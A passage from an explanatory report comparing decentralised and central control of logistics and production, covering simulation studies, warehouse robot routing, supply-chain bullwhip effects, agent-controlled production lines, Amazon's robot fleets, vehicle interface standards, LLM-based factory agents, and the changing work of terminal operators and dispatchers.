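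The studies also measured complexity differently. *Der Komplexitätswürfel* ("the complexity cube") describes a production system by several categories of complexity, each with its own vector, or list of numbers. The cube's dimensions are organisational, time-related and systemic. Windt and colleagues, and Philipp, used an evaluation system that includes this cube, and varied the number and diversity of workstations, orders, manufacturing processes and connections between them. All of these give the objects more ways to interfere with one another. Scholz-Reiter, Görges and Philipp varied only how often machines were available. Local choice handles an unavailable machine better than other kinds of disturbance, because the order can go to another machine, so it is unsurprising that autonomy helped more as machines failed more often.

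This explanation is plausible, but testing it would require applying both measures of autonomy to the same factory model. For now, a company can't apply one study's "best level of autonomy" to its own plant without checking how that study measured autonomy. *Evaluation System for Autonomous Control Methods in Coupled Planning and Control Systems* criticises existing evaluation systems for being mainly qualitative and leaving out the planning system. It proposes numerical measures of complexity, autonomy and performance, with autonomy measured by how tightly the objects are tied to the plan.

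### Savings for real companies, in simulation

The Bremen researchers also applied their methods to problems and data from actual companies, but the savings they reported were simulated.

At one vehicle compound, letting cars negotiate for parking spaces saved 112 person-workdays a year compared with assigning spaces centrally by fixed priorities. That is about half a year's work for one employee, which seems modest when large sites handle millions of cars a year.

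It is also doubtful whether decentralisation produced the saving. The negotiation did better because it compared the areas available at that moment, while the old system worked through a fixed list. But a central computer with the same data could calculate the same travel times and choose the same parking area. The study therefore shows that a rule using current information works better than one that doesn't, but not whether the cars need to apply it themselves. Later simulations of the compound added visits to its technical centre and tested more methods. Several decentralised methods did better than the conventional ones under certain conditions, but none was best under all conditions. Methods that kept travel times short could leave parking areas poorly used.

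The same doubt applies to a manufacturer of gear wheels, where an employee drove a small train round the machines once an hour to deliver parts and collect finished work. He made the full round even when some machines needed nothing, while others stood idle until he came. The researchers designed load carriers that report their position and the state of the delivery spaces, and software on the driver's mobile device that calculates when he should leave. In simulation, he drove fewer rounds. The load carriers supply the data, but one program decides when the train leaves.

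In the simulations for the company that rents out event equipment, negotiation between agents cut driving by 20,000 to 52,000 kilometres a year. This is a stronger case for negotiation because equipment is scattered over venues, bookings change at short notice and a vehicle can combine trips in many ways. However, the range is wide, and without the company's total mileage it is hard to tell whether even 52,000 kilometres is a large saving.

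Decentralised control was less promising for clothing. Retailers cancel or change orders during the months that clothes spend in transit, so the researchers designed a system that matches bundles of clothes to orders along the way. They built a prototype with radio tags on the garments and assessed its costs as well as its logistics. The system proved difficult to apply because there are so many garments and few technologies can be attached to them. Each garment is also worth far less than a car, so a device can cost more than it saves.

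### A stronger central competitor

A decentralised method can look good because the central method it is compared with is poor. Several of the early Bremen comparisons used very simple planning methods, and the car compound's fixed list involved almost no planning. The 2010 study is more convincing because it used a genetic algorithm for central planning, but central methods have improved since then.

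*Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents a central system for directing warehouse robots. The system divides the floor into a grid and plans up to 20 time steps ahead. The robots carry out the first five steps, and then the system plans again. Each time, a neural network ranks the robots by priority, and a conventional program plans their paths in that order, with each robot avoiding the paths already planned.

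The ranking matters because a robot near the bottom may find every route blocked. With 120 robots, the number of possible rankings has 199 digits, so the system can't try them all. The network learned which rankings tend to keep traffic moving by trial and error in a simulated warehouse. In the main tests, it proposed five rankings each time, and the program chose the one with the best paths.

The researchers compared this system with a decentralised rule called PIBT, which decides the robots' moves locally, one step at a time. A robot blocking a more urgent one temporarily takes on that robot's priority so that it can move aside. They also tested two strong central methods. One searches for a good set of priorities. The other, which won a robot-routing competition in 2023, starts with PIBT's moves and improves them centrally. The tests used two simulated warehouses, one resembling an Amazon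 site and the other shaped like a site run by the automation company Symbotic, with far more obstacles and narrow passages. The table gives the average number of tasks each robot completed in 800 time steps.

| Method | Amazon-style, 80 robots | Amazon-style, 120 robots | Symbotic-style, 80 robots | Symbotic-style, 120 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIBT (decentralised) | 21.2 | 16.1 | 5.2 | 2.7 |
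| Central search for priorities | 22.1 | 3.4 | 20.8 | 1.8 |
| 2023 competition winner | 29.7 | 23.6 | 16.3 | 10.1 |
| Learned priorities | 31.8 | 25.6 | 18.4 | 11.3 |

The learned system completed at least 50 per cent more tasks than PIBT in the Amazon-style warehouse and 3.5 to just over 4 times as many in the Symbotic-style one. Even when each method had the fleet size and planning horizon that suited it best, the learned system completed 73 per cent more tasks in the first warehouse and more than 3 times as many in the second.

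The study's headline gain of about 25 per cent is the average improvement over the same path planner with random priorities. MIT News' *AI system learns to keep warehouse robot traffic running smoothly* describes it more broadly as a gain "over other methods". The learned system's advantage over the 2023 competition winner was between 7 and 13 per cent, and with 80 robots in the Symbotic-style warehouse it did worse than the central search for priorities.

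That central search had one second to compute each plan. In the Symbotic-style warehouse this was enough for 80 robots, but with 120 it ran out of time and fell behind even PIBT. Advocates of autonomous control had long warned, correctly in this case, that central planning fails in this way as a system grows. But Zheng and colleagues solved the problem with a faster central method, so the difficulty of searching through every possibility is not by itself a reason to decentralise control.

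An analysis of one traffic jam helps explain why central control did so well. Some robots at the edge of the jam moved away from their own destinations, losing time but opening a passage for robots stuck further in. The queue length estimator can't produce detours that delay one robot to help others. Such detours are more useful in narrow aisles, where one robot can hold up many others, than on an open floor.

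The study doesn't overturn the Bremen finding about disturbances, because its robots never break down and all move in step on a grid. Only the stream of new tasks changes. PIBT is also only one decentralised rule, designed for speed. It took at most 0.27 seconds for each planning step in these tests, while the learned system took at least 0.65, and it can direct thousands of robots in real time. A rule that looked further ahead might do better. Symbotic funded the research and employs two of the authors, and MIT News describes the learned system as still far from use in a real warehouse. Even so, anyone who now claims that decentralised control is more efficient on a crowded floor needs to compare it with methods like the learned system.

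### Chains of separate companies

Within one warehouse, the operating company can choose to use a central planner. In a supply chain, each company owns its stock and makes its own decisions, so control is decentralised from the start. The beer game, a role-playing exercise that originated at MIT around 1960, shows what can go wrong. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a brewery. Each week, they fill the orders they receive and place an order with the next company up the chain. They see only the orders from their direct customer, and deliveries take several weeks. Players pay to hold stock, and they pay more when they fail to deliver.

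Small changes in what customers buy typically turn into large swings at the brewery. This is called the bullwhip effect, and it can happen even when nobody panics or makes a mistake. Suppose every company wants to hold one week's sales in stock, so it orders what it has just sold, plus or minus any change in that target. For simplicity, assume that orders and deliveries take no time. Customers have been buying 100 cases a week, and now they permanently buy 110.

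| | Before | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers buy | 100 | 110 | 110 |
| Retailer orders | 100 | 120 | 110 |
| Wholesaler orders | 100 | 140 | 100 |
| Distributor orders | 100 | 180 | 60 |
| Brewery produces | 100 | 260 | 0 |

The retailer sells 110 cases and wants ten more in stock, so it orders 120. The wholesaler takes this for a rise of 20 in weekly demand and orders 140. Each company mistakes its customer's one-off stock increase for lasting demand and adds to it, until a 10 per cent rise in retail sales makes the brewery produce 260 cases one week and none the next. Software agents following the same rule would place the same orders. Real delivery times make the swings worse, because companies have to order for several weeks ahead.

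If all four companies can see what customers buy, but each still decides for itself, they all know that demand is 110, so each adds only ten cases to its own stock. The brewery produces 150 cases in the first week and 110 a week from then on. A central planner could do better by building up the 40 extra cases over four weeks, so that the brewery never produces more than 120 in a week. In this example, most of the improvement comes from sharing information, and a smaller part comes from giving someone authority over the whole chain.

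*A Framework on Centralised to Decentralised Logistics Control Structures* (Hopman, Fransen and colleagues, 2022) also distinguishes between who decides and who has the information. It notes that companies may distrust a central control tower and be unwilling to give it their data. Companies can avoid putting one party in charge by sharing information widely and making decisions locally, but they still have to share their data.

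They also simulated two Dutch transport operations, using real data. In one, barges carry dry bulk goods from a production site to three places that use them. Each barge is a separate business in a cooperative, and a central planner sends it to the place that will run out first. The researchers compared this with letting skippers choose their own destination. Both arrangements delivered the required amount over the year, but stocks and the barges' earnings varied much more when the skippers chose.

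Under the simulation's escalation rule, a place that expected critically low stock could claim the next barge, whatever the skipper preferred. If several places did this at once, the central rule decided between them. Places often had to claim barges, so skippers were free to choose mainly when their choice did no harm. Hopman and colleagues conclude that central control suits this steady and predictable chain better, although decentralised control gives skippers more say.

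They reached the opposite conclusion about trucks that take containers from an inland terminal to customers. Human planners there assign the trucks by hand. In the simulation, each container held a sealed-bid auction in which trucks offered a price and departure and arrival times. Punctuality changed by less than one percentage point, but the trucks drove shorter distances because they could more often deliver one container and collect another on the same trip. As with the cars, the comparison leaves out a modern central planner. The result supports replacing manual assignment in a fast-changing operation, but a central program might have found the same combined trips.

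### How much central authority is worth keeping?

Even if efficiency were the only concern, a company would keep a good deal of central authority. The Bremen tests of coupling strategies, which tie the objects to parts of a central schedule, come closest to measuring how much. No strategy performed best in every situation. Strategies that kept closely to the schedule did best in static conditions, while those that gave the objects more freedom mostly did better in highly dynamic ones. Strategies in which the order of jobs at each machine was decided locally did particularly well. A later study with real production data confirmed these results.

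For the factory that makes the pump housings, this suggests a central schedule on ordinary days and permission to depart from it when a spindle fails. In a crowded warehouse, central control of traffic is more efficient, at least for fleets of around a hundred robots. Between companies, it is more efficient to share sales data first, and then to add some power to override individual choices when a customer is about to run out of stock. In each case, someone must decide when the objects may depart from the plan and when they must return to it.

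Performance may fall at the highest level of autonomy, and decentralised control may bring no gain where conditions are steady. The comparisons are also based on punctuality, distance and throughput, and generally leave out the harm done when nobody can explain a delay or stop a mistake from spreading. Where central and decentralised control perform about equally well, as the central plan and the bee-inspired rule did when there were no breakdowns, a company could therefore keep the central plan for oversight with almost no loss of efficiency.

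## How much of today's logistics and production is really decentralised?

Very little of today's logistics and production is decentralised, if that means goods, machines and vehicles decide among themselves what happens next. Between 1999 and 2007, two companies tried full decentralisation on real equipment. Both got good technical results, but the approach didn't spread. In today's large robot fleets, central software still assigns the work, although the robots control more of their own movement than they used to.

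Four questions help to place an installation on this scale: who assigns tasks, who picks routes, who settles right of way, and who handles exceptions such as breakdowns.

### DaimlerChrysler's cylinder-head line

In 1999, the carmaker DaimlerChrysler installed an agent-controlled production system, known as Production 2000+, at its plant in Stuttgart-Untertürkheim. The system made cylinder heads and served as a bypass to an existing line. *Self-Organizing Manufacturing Control* (Bussmann and Schild, 2000) describes how it worked.

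At least two machines could perform each operation, and each machine had three conveyors, one leading into it, one running past it and one running back. A workpiece could therefore skip a broken machine or circle until a busy one had room. Every workpiece, machine and switch had its own agent. When a workpiece entered the system or left a machine, its agent requested bids for the next operations, much as in Smith's contract net protocol. Each bid contained the number of workpieces the machine was holding and the number of required operations it could perform. The agent chose the machine holding the fewest workpieces and broke ties by the number of operations.

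This count included finished workpieces that couldn't yet leave. Suppose a milling machine may hold six workpieces. Two are waiting, and four are finished but stuck because every drill is full. The queue length estimator would count only the two waiting jobs and keep sending work. Under DaimlerChrysler's rule, the milling machine has reached its limit and stops bidding. The machines before it then fill up with workpieces they can't pass on, and they stop bidding too. Eventually the blockage reaches the loading station, and no new workpieces come in. The system therefore limits its intake without a central computer that measures the total load.

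Repairs and repeated operations sometimes send a workpiece back to an earlier machine, which could have caused a deadlock, where objects wait for one another and none can proceed. Suppose a mill and a drill are both full with six workpieces, and each has finished with one that only the other can take next. Neither can make room. The designers therefore let a full machine bid with a warning, and let a workpiece enter a full machine if it has no other option. Moving a workpiece from the drill to the mill leaves seven at the mill and five at the drill, so the drill can then take one from the mill and both return to six. Bussmann and Schild proved that these rules can't produce a deadlock between machines, provided that engineers define a main direction of flow without loops. They also admit that the basic auction doesn't guarantee that every workpiece eventually gets a machine, so the prototype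 needed an additional mechanism.

The agent at each switch decided where to send the workpiece next on the way to its chosen machine. If the exit leading straight towards the machine was free, the agent sent the workpiece that way. Otherwise, the agent sent it on a detour and raised its priority by one, which improved its chances at the next switch.

In a simulated run of 63 hours with 36 machines, using breakdown patterns from real machines, the system produced 70.54 workpieces an hour. The theoretical maximum was 70.73, so even a perfect central planner could have made only about twelve more workpieces in the whole run. Tests on the real bypass nearly reached the simulated throughput. DaimlerChrysler later moved the line to another site, added two machines and ran it for five years, until production of that cylinder head ended.

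Years of daily operation are strong evidence that decentralised control can run a real production line, but weaker evidence that decentralisation caused the high throughput. Existing lines reached at most 75 per cent of their theoretical maximum, but they lacked this line's three conveyors and interchangeable machines, which a central controller could also have used.

The auction worked well, but DaimlerChrysler didn't build a second system. The main benefit of the first was that it could process almost any product, and the company would have had to pay for this flexibility long before it knew whether it would need it. In practice, a line made no more than two or three major variants at a time, so the flexibility was mostly unnecessary. Simpler systems, in which an overhead gantry loads the machines, raised productivity by a similar amount and cost less.

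### Egemin's vehicles

Egemin, a Belgian maker of automated guided vehicles, had a different reason to decentralise. Its customers wanted vehicles that could switch to a better job on the way and could leave or rejoin the fleet without disrupting it. In the existing systems, a central server planned the schedule, sent the commands and continually checked each vehicle's status. Weyns, Holvoet and colleagues (2008), in *Decentralized Control of Automatic Guided Vehicles*, grant that central control made the systems reliable and predictable, and made errors easy to diagnose. Between 2004 and 2007, Egemin and the Katholieke Universiteit Leuven developed a decentralised alternative with about 100,000 lines of code, which took more than eight person-years.

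An agent on board each vehicle chose its actions, while an agent for each transport job ran on a computer in the warehouse. In one version, the agents found one another through simulated fields. Waiting jobs emitted attracting fields, which reached further for urgent jobs, and vehicles emitted repelling fields. Idle vehicles therefore moved towards the work without all heading for the same load. No assignment was final until a vehicle reached its load and began the job. A second version used an extended contract net protocol instead.

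The vehicles also settled right of way among themselves by a vote, which Weyns and Holvoet (2007) describe in *Architectural Design of a Situated Multiagent System for Controlling Automatic Guided Vehicles*. Before it moved, a vehicle marked the floor area it was about to cover and sent this to every vehicle near enough to collide with it. A vehicle that had already reserved part of the area refused. If the other vehicle had also only requested the area, the one with the higher priority won. The vehicle could move once all the others had agreed. After a refusal, it waited for a random time and asked again.

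In a simulation with 14 vehicles, 45 jobs appeared at once, as they might when a truck arrives. With the fields, the fleet finished them in about two-fifths of the time it needed when each job was immediately and permanently assigned to the best available vehicle. The difference is large, but the baseline was again weak, because a central server could also have kept revising its assignments.

Constant reconsideration requires many radio messages, which was one of the main concerns when Egemin's staff and outside evaluators examined the design. Their test case was a planned tobacco warehouse system with 12 vehicles and about 120 transports an hour. In later measurements, network use doubled when the fleet grew from three vehicles to five, but Egemin's experts still considered network use acceptable for 12. However, the demonstrator had only two vehicles, and the researchers tested larger fleets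 mainly in simulation, so Egemin's evidence is much weaker than the evidence from five years of cylinder-head production.

Decentralisation would also have changed the work of Egemin's own staff. The company's layout engineers wrote rules for particular places in a warehouse, such as where a vehicle should wait after dropping a load. In the new system, they would have had to tune a negotiation protocol for each customer, which takes different skills. Weyns and colleagues therefore advised introducing decentralisation step by step.

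A decade later, the rest of the industry still relied mainly on central control. In a December 2019 survey, *Automated Guided Vehicle Systems, State-Of-The-Art Control Algorithms and Techniques*, De Ryck, Versteyhe and Debrouwere found that almost all the vehicle systems in use or on sale had one central controller for the whole fleet. Customers' safety fears were probably part of the reason. *Balancing Centralised Control with Vehicle Autonomy in AGV Systems*, a 2015 paper, observes that customers want flexibility, which requires vehicles with some autonomy, but often see that autonomy as a safety hazard. It proposes a setting that shifts the balance smoothly between central control and the vehicles, and tests it in a simulation of a small production site.

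### Amazon's warehouse robots

Amazon operates more robots than any other organisation, over a million according to Infobae's *Amazon superó el millón de robots en sus depósitos* (2026). Some carry whole shelves to workers, and others take packages to the chute for their destination. According to *DeepFleet* (2025), from the company's robotics division, the robots carry out tasks "issued by a centralized coordinator", so they don't choose which shelf to fetch or bargain with each other for jobs.

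DeepFleet is a set of four AI models that Amazon trained on the recorded movements of its robots to predict what a fleet will do next. The most accurate model overall uses only information about a robot's surroundings, including the 30 nearest robots. A model that treated the whole floor as an image did worst. This comparison concerns only how much information a model needs for a good prediction. It isn't evidence for decentralised control, because central software can use that prediction as easily as a robot can.

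The researchers tested how well each model predicted the next 60 seconds, using seven days of data from seven warehouse floors left out of training. The best model misplaced robots by 8.7 metres on average, even after a correction for differences in timing. It predicted congestion much better, with a relative error of 3.4 per cent in the share of travel time that robots lose to delays caused by other robots. If robots really lost 20 per cent of their time this way, the best model's estimate would be off by about 0.7 percentage points and the image model's by about 37.

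These tests measure prediction, and the paper presents better routing and rescheduling as applications that the models are meant to support. When Amazon announced DeepFleet, however, it said the technology would coordinate the robots' movements and improve the fleet's travel time by 10 per cent. In October 2026, Infobae reported that Amazon says it has already cut travel time by that amount. The figure is Amazon's own, and tests of prediction can't confirm it. If it is right, it shows how much a central traffic system can gain from better forecasts.

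Grid-storage robots, which run on rails across the top of a block of stacked bins, are no more independent. In the systems of AutoStore and Ocado, two of the best-known suppliers, central software assigns the jobs and manages the traffic.

Amazon plans to let one type of robot make more decisions itself. In June 2026, it presented a new version of Proteus, a low, wheeled robot that moves heavy carts, as part of a European investment (BNN Bloomberg, *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push*, 2026). Workers can give it tasks in ordinary language, and Amazon's head of robotics, Scott Dresser, says that it then "figures out the priority, the route, the timing". Engadget's *Amazon's new Proteus warehouse robot is fully autonomous* reports that Amazon is testing the robot in its laboratories and plans to use it in Europe from the first half of 2027.

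If Dresser is right, software will make some choices that workers used to enter through a special program. But a person still assigns the task, and Dresser doesn't say whether the robot's own computer or a central one works out the priority. He also doesn't mention robots negotiating with one another. "Fully autonomous" in the headline means roughly that Proteus needs little guidance once it has a job.

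### Mixed fleets and their interfaces

Many sites combine vehicles from several manufacturers with conveyors, cranes and manual workstations. Markaj, Jobs and Gehlhoff (2026) observe that designers almost always fix the division of authority between vehicles and central control in advance. Their paper, *World-Model-Aware Responsibility Allocation in Heterogeneous Logistics Systems*, proposes shifting that authority during operation instead. The interfaces that connect a mixed fleet show where designers usually place authority.

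VDA 5050, a standard from the German Association of the Automotive Industry, is designed for central control. It covers messages between automated guided vehicles and a "master control". The master control sends each vehicle an order, and the vehicle regularly reports its position and condition. In version 2.0, from 2022, an order lists the points and connecting segments of a route, and the master control releases them one stretch at a time. A vehicle has to stop at the end of the released stretch, so the master control can settle right of way at a crossing by releasing it to one vehicle and making the other wait. It can also send commands that take effect immediately, such as a pause.

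A vehicle can still have a good deal of intelligence under this arrangement, such as the ability to find its own way between two points. But the standard covers only communication between each vehicle and the master control. Egemin's vehicles voted among themselves on which of them could cross, so they would have needed another channel for those messages.

Open-RMF, an open-source framework supported by the Open Source Robotics Foundation, allows more negotiation. It connects fleets that each have their own fleet manager. When a task comes in, a dispatcher requests bids from the fleets and assigns the task to the fleet with the best bid. The fleets also enter their planned movements in a shared schedule. If two plans conflict, the fleets propose alternatives and a separate program chooses among them. Markaj and colleagues add that Open-RMF locks shared resources, which can keep two robots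 from entering the same lift.

Bidding between fleets resembles the contract net protocol, but each bidder is a whole fleet. A hospital with one fleet for meals and another for laundry would have two central systems that negotiate with each other, while the robots in each fleet could still play no part in choosing their tasks. Even between the fleets, the dispatcher, the schedule and the final choice among plans are central. Companies can therefore use open interfaces to combine equipment from many suppliers and still keep a control hierarchy.

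### Agents in factories

In manufacturing, it is hard to tell from the label "agent-based" who makes the decisions. Manufacturing Management's *Agent-based system drives Mercedes C Class production* describes ProVis.Agent, used on the Mercedes C-class assembly lines, as the world's first agent-based production control system, though Production 2000+ has a better claim to that title. ProVis.Agent detects disruptions, estimates their effects and works out what a control-room worker needs to do to meet the production target. It might recommend postponing a break, moving staff or changing the sequence of cars. The worker acts on the advice, so a person still has authority over the response to disruptions.

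Agents have more authority in the model factory of SmartFactory-KL, a German research and demonstration centre. *Efficient production with agent-based systems*, by the supplier HARTING, reports that software for each product chooses a route there at short notice among flexibly arranged workstations. HARTING says this removes the need for an extensive central system covering every possible route. This is a vendor's claim about a demonstration plant, and DaimlerChrysler's experience suggests that cost would be the harder test.

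The newest proposals use large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Older agents followed rules such as "join the shortest queue", whereas an agent with a language model can interpret instructions and reports in ordinary language and reason about situations that no rule covers. *Toward Self-Organizing Production Logistics* (Klein, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes one such design from KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm. It is intended for factories that build new products partly from used components, whose condition is often unknown until someone inspects them.

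The KTH design has three layers. The physical layer contains conveyors, storage systems, mobile robots, robot arms and people. Klein and colleagues model people as "high-capability and knowledge-intensive resources" who handle exceptions and make decisions when information is incomplete or ambiguous. Leitão and Restivo classed operators as resources twenty years earlier, but Klein and colleagues explain more fully what they expect people to contribute.

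The decision-making layer contains two kinds of agent. "Embodied" agents belong to a physical resource, such as a mobile robot, and can accept tasks, report changes or negotiate who does what. Each can access its machine only through a virtual representation that shows the machine's state and the available actions, which should help keep its commands safe. "Non-embodied" agents, which have no machine of their own, divide up tasks, monitor progress or run simulations. One manages digital twins, which are virtual models of the equipment, so that the other agents can compare the likely results of several actions before any equipment moves.

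The knowledge layer gives all agents a common description of products, machines and tasks. Without it, one agent might treat a used gearbox as a finished product while another treats it as a part. The layer also contains the rules, safety requirements and escalation mechanisms that limit what agents may do, and stores logs of their actions. For instance, a rule could require an agent to ask a person before using a component of doubtful quality.

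Klein and colleagues plan to test a first version in a laboratory. An assembly station will request a kit of parts. One person will pick the parts from storage, a mobile robot will transport them, and a robot arm will put the kit together. A second person will handle the containers at the kitting station, and a third will receive the finished kit. The researchers will then disturb the work by stopping the mobile robot on its way, adding an urgent order, or having the person in the storage area pick the wrong part.

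These tests may include a supervisor agent that would follow the progress of the whole task, receive reports of disturbances and help coordinate the recovery. The researchers treat it as an experimental variable, to find out how its presence affects the quality of decisions. Suppose the mobile robot stops with half the parts on board. Without a supervisor, the agents for the robot, the arm and the people would have to agree on who fetches the parts, whereas a supervisor could see that the arm will soon be idle and organise a replacement delivery. The project leaves open whether a self-organising system works better with something close to a central controller.

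The design also gives people a role above the agents, at least on paper. Klein and colleagues list "human governance" as a requirement, and rate its contribution as strong for protecting throughput and service but only supporting for quick responses and growth. These ratings are the researchers' own judgements, not measurements. In the planned test, three people will do manual work rather than govern the system, though the test will also examine how to involve operators when something goes wrong.

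The KTH design is an early concept with a planned demonstrator. Its first research question is how individual agents with language models react to a disturbance and what strategies they choose. An engineer can answer that question for the shortest-queue rule by reading the rule, but with a language model has to run the system and watch, and may see a different response the next time. When the researchers published the concept in April 2026, they still had to design the detailed experiments, and they also planned to study existing factories where such a system might be useful.

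### Is self-management replacing hierarchy?

The table compares installations that have operated, at least as a demonstrator, and the usual arrangement under VDA 5050.

| System | Tasks | Route | Right of way | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DaimlerChrysler's cylinder-head line, in production until the part's end | Workpieces and machines, by auction | Switches, one step at a time | Switches, by priority | Workpieces go to other machines |
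| Egemin's earlier vehicle systems, in commercial use | Central server | Central server | Central server | Central server can reassign a job |
| Egemin's decentralised system, demonstrated with two vehicles | Vehicles and job agents | Vehicles | Vehicles, by vote and priority | Vehicles, but an operator can take over |
| Amazon's storage and sorting robots, in use | Central coordinator | Central software, by Amazon's account | Central software, by Amazon's account | Operators, with some advice from software |
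| A fleet under VDA 5050, in use | Master control | Master control, though vehicles may plan the details | Master control | Master control can pause vehicles |

Of these systems, only DaimlerChrysler's let the objects make all four decisions during years of regular production, and it closed long ago. In the present systems, a centre assigns the tasks. They differ mainly in how much freedom a vehicle has on the way to its destination, which is the kind of autonomy that least affects whose order goes first.

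Forecasts of a wider shift to decentralised control have a poor record so far. De Ryck and colleagues saw a trend towards decentralisation in 2019, and cited a 2017 market report that called it a technology of the future. Both they and Schmidt, Reith and colleagues, in *Research on Decentralized Control Strategies for Automated Vehicle-based In-house Transport Systems* (2020), argued that central control struggles as fleets grow. Yet Amazon has added hundreds of thousands of robots and kept a central coordinator. This is easier because the robots are spread over hundreds of warehouses, so no single computer has to plan for a million of them. Even so, a large site has far more robots than the 14 vehicles in Egemin's simulation.

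Company announcements are not a reliable guide either. In October 2025, Amazon announced Blue Jay, a system that coordinates several robot arms, in *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025). By February 2026, it had stopped using Blue Jay in its operations, though it said it would keep the underlying technology. Project Eluna, announced at the same time, is an AI system that can act on its own to some extent, but Amazon says its purpose is to help operators make better decisions.

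Self-management is therefore partly replacing hierarchy in movement, but mostly not in the allocation of work. Vehicles that once followed magnets in the floor can now steer around a pallet without instructions from a server, but companies have been much slower to let them decide which pallet to fetch. The cylinder-head line suggests that technical impossibility isn't the reason. A central system is easier to predict and diagnose, staff already know how to configure it, and it has been good enough for most companies.

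## What work is left for people?

People who work with automated logistics systems decide fewer individual movements than they used to. They spend more time setting limits for the machines and dealing with problems the machines can't handle, and they still do manual jobs that nobody has managed to automate. Most of this would also happen if a central computer controlled the machines, so it isn't specific to decentralised control. One example is a container terminal in Hamburg, where the driverless vehicles mostly don't control themselves, although they appear to.

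### Who does what at Altenwerder

In 2005, the sociologist Stephan Cramer studied Container Terminal Altenwerder, which is run by the port company HHLA. He observed the work on site and interviewed three senior experts who worked there. *Der Mensch in der Logistik* (Blutner, Cramer and Haertel, 2006), a University of Dortmund report on people in logistics, describes the study. Cramer called the terminal a hybrid system, meaning that people and machines both make decisions in it. This is a looser use of "hybrid" than in the term "hybrid control" used so far.

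In 2005, a container for export went through these steps:

| Step | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Check the container's data and condition when the truck arrives | Operators |
| Drive to the storage block and call a crane | Truck driver |
| Put the container in a calculated position and restack it later if necessary | Automatic storage crane |
| Draw up the loading plan for the ship | Ship planner, with software that reduces restacking |
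| Turn the plan into work packages for the equipment | Software |
| Carry the container to the quay | Storage crane, then a driverless vehicle |
| Lift it on to a platform on the quay crane | Automatic trolley |
| Fit the twistlocks that will hold it in place | Workers on the platform |
| Set it down on the ship | Crane driver, with a second, manual trolley |

People therefore dealt with the container itself at the gate and at the ship. Between the two, their main contribution was the loading plan.

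The 53 driverless vehicles, diesel-powered automated guided vehicles (AGVs), ran between 14 storage blocks and 14 quay cranes. The terminal's logistics software turned work packages into transport orders, a separate AGV management system calculated the routes, and a navigation system located every vehicle in real time. Together, these systems avoided sending a vehicle too far from the right block, and they brought vehicle and storage crane to the same spot without human help. The head of operations told Cramer that the interaction of these three levels produced decisions automatically.

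The vehicles decided very little. Shared software set their jobs and routes, so they didn't negotiate over either. Each vehicle, moving or standing, closed off an area to the others, which made collisions almost impossible.

### Why Cramer calls the operators problem solvers

Eight operators worked in the control room, two each as shift managers, ship planners, waterside operators and process controllers. Some disturbances were routine, such as containers arriving late or cargo too bulky to fit in a container. When something disrupted loading, the waterside operators rearranged the work packages by hand.

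The process controllers handled the less common problems with the vehicles. If an AGV broke down, the others couldn't drive round it until a process controller marked the area as blocked. The controller had to do this under time pressure.

Cramer's other case is odder. Four quay cranes were working close together, and each AGV should have turned inland as soon as it had delivered its container, but the traffic was too dense for the right-angled turn. The vehicles drove on along the quay to the end of the row of cranes and bunched up there before heading back to the storage blocks. Staff could explain this afterwards, but nobody had expected it. The process controllers stopped the bunching by marking areas at the end of the row as blocked, and used this workaround until the AGV management system had a permanent fix.

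Cramer calls the operators problem solvers because of incidents like this one. People had set all the parameters of the AGV system, but it produced a fault they hadn't foreseen, and solving it quickly took experience and improvisation. Working from a control room made this harder. At a conventional terminal, the people who made mistakes were on the spot and could often see trouble coming, whereas the Altenwerder operators had to work out from a distance what the vehicles were doing. Altenwerder responded by employing two process controllers at a time instead of one, so automation created work in this role.

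Interviews with three senior experts are good evidence that these incidents happened and that the staff coped. They don't show how often such incidents occurred or how often an operator chose the wrong remedy.

### The terminal since then

HHLA has since automated more of the terminal and moved more of its people indoors. By late 2023 the fleet had grown to 95 vehicles, all battery-powered, according to HHLA's *Farewell to fossil fuels* (2023). The terminal still had 14 quay cranes.

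The bigger change for people is at the quay cranes. In 2005 the crane driver set each container down on the ship with a manual trolley. HHLA's *Innovative leap in the Port of Hamburg* (2026) announced that the company's first three remote-controlled quay cranes would be fully in operation that February. HHLA received three more in April, according to its *Three additional remote-controlled container gantry cranes for CTA* (2026), and plans to replace all 14 by 2030. About 70 crane drivers have retrained, partly on a simulator. According to SAT.1 Regional's *Erste ferngesteuerte Containerbrücken vor Inbetriebnahme* (2026), they now work in an office building with video images and joysticks. Supervisors and lashers (the workers who secure containers) are retraining too, because the new cranes change how they work.

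The terminal's rail cranes are also moving to remote control. Railvolution's *Remote-controlled rail handling at Container Terminal Altenwerder* (2026) describes one new crane built for remote control and one older crane that HHLA converted. A driver can still operate the converted crane from its cabin, which is a sensible fallback as long as some drivers stay in practice.

Remote control differs from handing a decision to a machine because the driver still guides the container, at least for the part of the movement that isn't automatic. The driver therefore keeps some of the skill but loses the feel of the crane. According to research cited in *Wandel von Produktionsarbeit* (Hirsch-Kreinsen, 2014), control rooms cut operators off from the "vibrations, sounds, and smells" by which they used to judge the state of a plant, and they may then intervene wrongly. HHLA expects the cranes to make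 handling more efficient, but when it presented them in January, its chief executive declined to say how many more containers they would handle.

### The dispatcher

Dispatchers at haulage companies used to decide which truck should collect which shipment. By 2005, software could suggest a truck. Ideally, the customer typed the details into a web form, the dispatcher accepted the program's suggestion, and the driver received the order with a route. Tobias Haertel, who wrote the haulage chapter of the Dortmund report, interviewed the IT officer of a medium-sized haulier, several software makers and a consultant, and found that people often had to step in. A customer might name a large factory but not the building. The dispatcher and driver then had to phone around to find the sender, and if they failed, the order was lost. Data also went missing when companies that used different formats exchanged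 it.

So the dispatcher's main task changed from choosing a truck to judging the software's proposal, and a lot of time went into repairing the data behind it. Weyer (2008), in *Management hochautomatisierter hybrider Systeme*, reproduces a scale of automation. At one stage the computer acts only if a person confirms its proposal. At a higher stage it acts unless the person objects, at a still higher one it reports what it has done only when asked, and at the top it ignores people. The haulage software was at the first of these stages. The dispatcher formally still made every decision, but someone who confirms 200 proposals in a shift and rejects two can easily stop reading them.

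If the trucks bid among themselves, as in the Dutch container simulation, even the confirmation would be unnecessary. But bidding would not supply the missing building, because every truck would have the same incomplete address.

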